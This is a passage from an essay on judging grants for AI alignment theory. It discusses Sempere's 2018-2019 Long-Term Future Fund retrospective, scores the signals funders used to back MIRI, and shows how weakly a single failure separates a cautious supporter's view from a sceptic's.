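MIRI is only one organisation, and few people have checked how a whole set of similar grants turned out. Nuño Sempere (2021) did so in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. He briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and judged from what he found whether the project had succeeded. He rated 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because he might have appeared to have a conflict of interest.

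| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The top two categories contain 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, and about 41% of the money. If all six grants with very little information also succeeded, the rate would be 74% of grants. He first assumed that grantees who left little trace online had probably failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

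Readers can learn little about theory from the ratings. Sempere published only two examples, a maker of videos about AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. He kept the other assessments private because a mistaken public judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. The April 2019 round included MIRI, Alex Turner and the three independent researchers whom Alex Zhu recommended, but readers cannot tell whether or how Sempere rated them.

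In reply to a reader, he added that individuals pursuing research had mostly produced visible results, and that those who had not seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. He had also judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A theorist could pass this test by finishing a paper, even if it never made any AI system safer.

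The retrospective is more useful for judging reputation. Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project and read the full version, drew a similar conclusion, but distinguished people who had produced something valuable from those who merely seemed prestigious. These findings support giving weight to a relevant record, but give less support to Dewey's reliance on MIRI's record, much of which was about recognising AI risk.

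Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar. A later survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers far more research, but it is organised by research topic and each entry received only about two hours of work. It can help a funder learn what people are working on, but not how often theory grants succeed.

### Scoring each sign

MIRI's history includes several kinds of disappointment, which should not all count against the same sign of progress. Research can fail because its ideas are wrong. It can also fail because an organisation carries out a good idea badly or chooses a plan it cannot finish. If circumstances change, even a correct theory can arrive too late or apply to machines that nobody builds.

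The private programme that MIRI began in 2017 failed, but Soares could not tell whether it failed in the first way, in the second way, or because the problem was too hard. MIRI closed its agent foundations team mainly because AI had advanced quickly and policymakers had become willing to listen, but also because there had been little technical progress. Bourgon admitted in an update that progress, including at MIRI, had been small compared with what was needed.

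| Sign | What it suggested | What followed | Whether the outcome bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews of quality, 2016 | Sound but mostly unimpressive papers | Two of the papers had led to logical induction, and the mixed-review draft reached a journal | Yes. The reviewers missed where some of the work was leading |
| Advisers' view of relevance, 2016 | Little use if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036 | Deep learning became the leading method, and no developer is known to use the theory | Yes. They look right so far |
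| Logical induction, 2016 | MIRI could make progress on its own agenda | A few researchers built on it, but most of the agenda was still open in 2026 | Partly. The progress was real, but its value for safety is still unknown |
| Eminent reviewer's praise, 2017 | A modest chance of very great value | No such value by 2026 | Hardly. A modest chance usually comes to nothing |
| Researchers' record and judgement | MIRI's staff would probably notice if an agenda was hopeless | They admitted that one programme had failed after almost four years | Partly. They were candid, but had chosen a programme that failed |
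| Uptake, 2017 | The theory did not apply to the AI systems of the time | Interest grew slowly and stayed mostly theoretical | Yes, for use on current systems, but not for long-term value |
| Hiring, 2018 to 2020 | Able engineers thought the private programme was worth joining | The programme largely failed | Yes. Their decision to join was a poor guide to its prospects |

The advisers' view of relevance has matched later events best so far. The reviews of quality matched them less well, but the reviewers had to judge papers one at a time, before anyone outside MIRI had read the result that connected two of them. These two outcomes can't show whether experts are generally better at judging relevance than quality.

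The engineers MIRI hired may have been as capable as Habryka thought, even though the research programme failed. Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he had nothing against MIRI but thought its hiring standards were too high. If he was right, MIRI could have grown faster without lowering the quality of its research, though it is hard to say what extra staff would have achieved in a failing programme.

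The eminent reviewer's praise is the hardest sign to score. Open Philanthropy claimed only a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value, without saying how large a chance it meant or when the value should appear, so almost any outcome is compatible with the claim. To learn from the grant, a funder would have had to write down a probability and a date.

### What one case cannot settle

Dewey published an estimate of around 10% for the chance that agent foundations would significantly help if it matured. Suppose people eventually agree that the theory matured and did not significantly help. Dewey would have given this outcome a probability of about 90%, and a sceptic who had put the chance of significant help at 2% would have given it 98%. The outcome would therefore favour the sceptic over Dewey by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. It would favour Dewey over an enthusiast who had put the chance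 at 80% by a factor of 90/20, or 4.5.

One failure is therefore evidence against an enthusiast's view, but it does little to settle whether a cautious supporter or a sceptic is right. If every programme like MIRI's has a 10% chance of success, a funder who backs 21 of them still has about an 11% chance of seeing them all fail. There have never been that many comparable programmes in alignment theory.

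Hindsight makes the evidence seem clearer than it is. Now that deep learning has succeeded, the advisers' doubts look obviously right, but people in 2016 could reasonably disagree about which methods would lead to advanced AI. The advisers recorded their doubts about the theory at the time. Hindsight affects the scores in the table more, because someone who already knows what happened has to choose which outcomes count. Logical induction, for example, looks successful if judged by whether others could use it to prove new things, but not if judged by whether it changed how companies build AI.

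In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that to renew its support after two years, it would probably need a stronger and more easily assessed case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. The machine learning programme ended the following year, so it did not meet the second condition. The third condition was so broad that almost any success could have met it.

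A funder would also need to know what happened to the theorists it turned down. Sempere looked only at people who had received money, and Open Philanthropy's explanations cover only the grants it made. Suppose 30% of the theorists a funder supports go on to do useful work. If 30% of those it turns down do too, its signs have not helped it choose. If only 5% of those it turns down do, the signs may have worked well, but the grants themselves may also explain the gap, because a theorist without one might take another job and never finish the research.

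A funder could estimate how much its money matters by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as Bol and colleagues did. It could then test how well its signs work by comparing strong and weak applicants among those it supported. Both comparisons need far more applicants than alignment theory had between 2013 and 2020, and an agreed way to recognise useful theory before anyone has used it.
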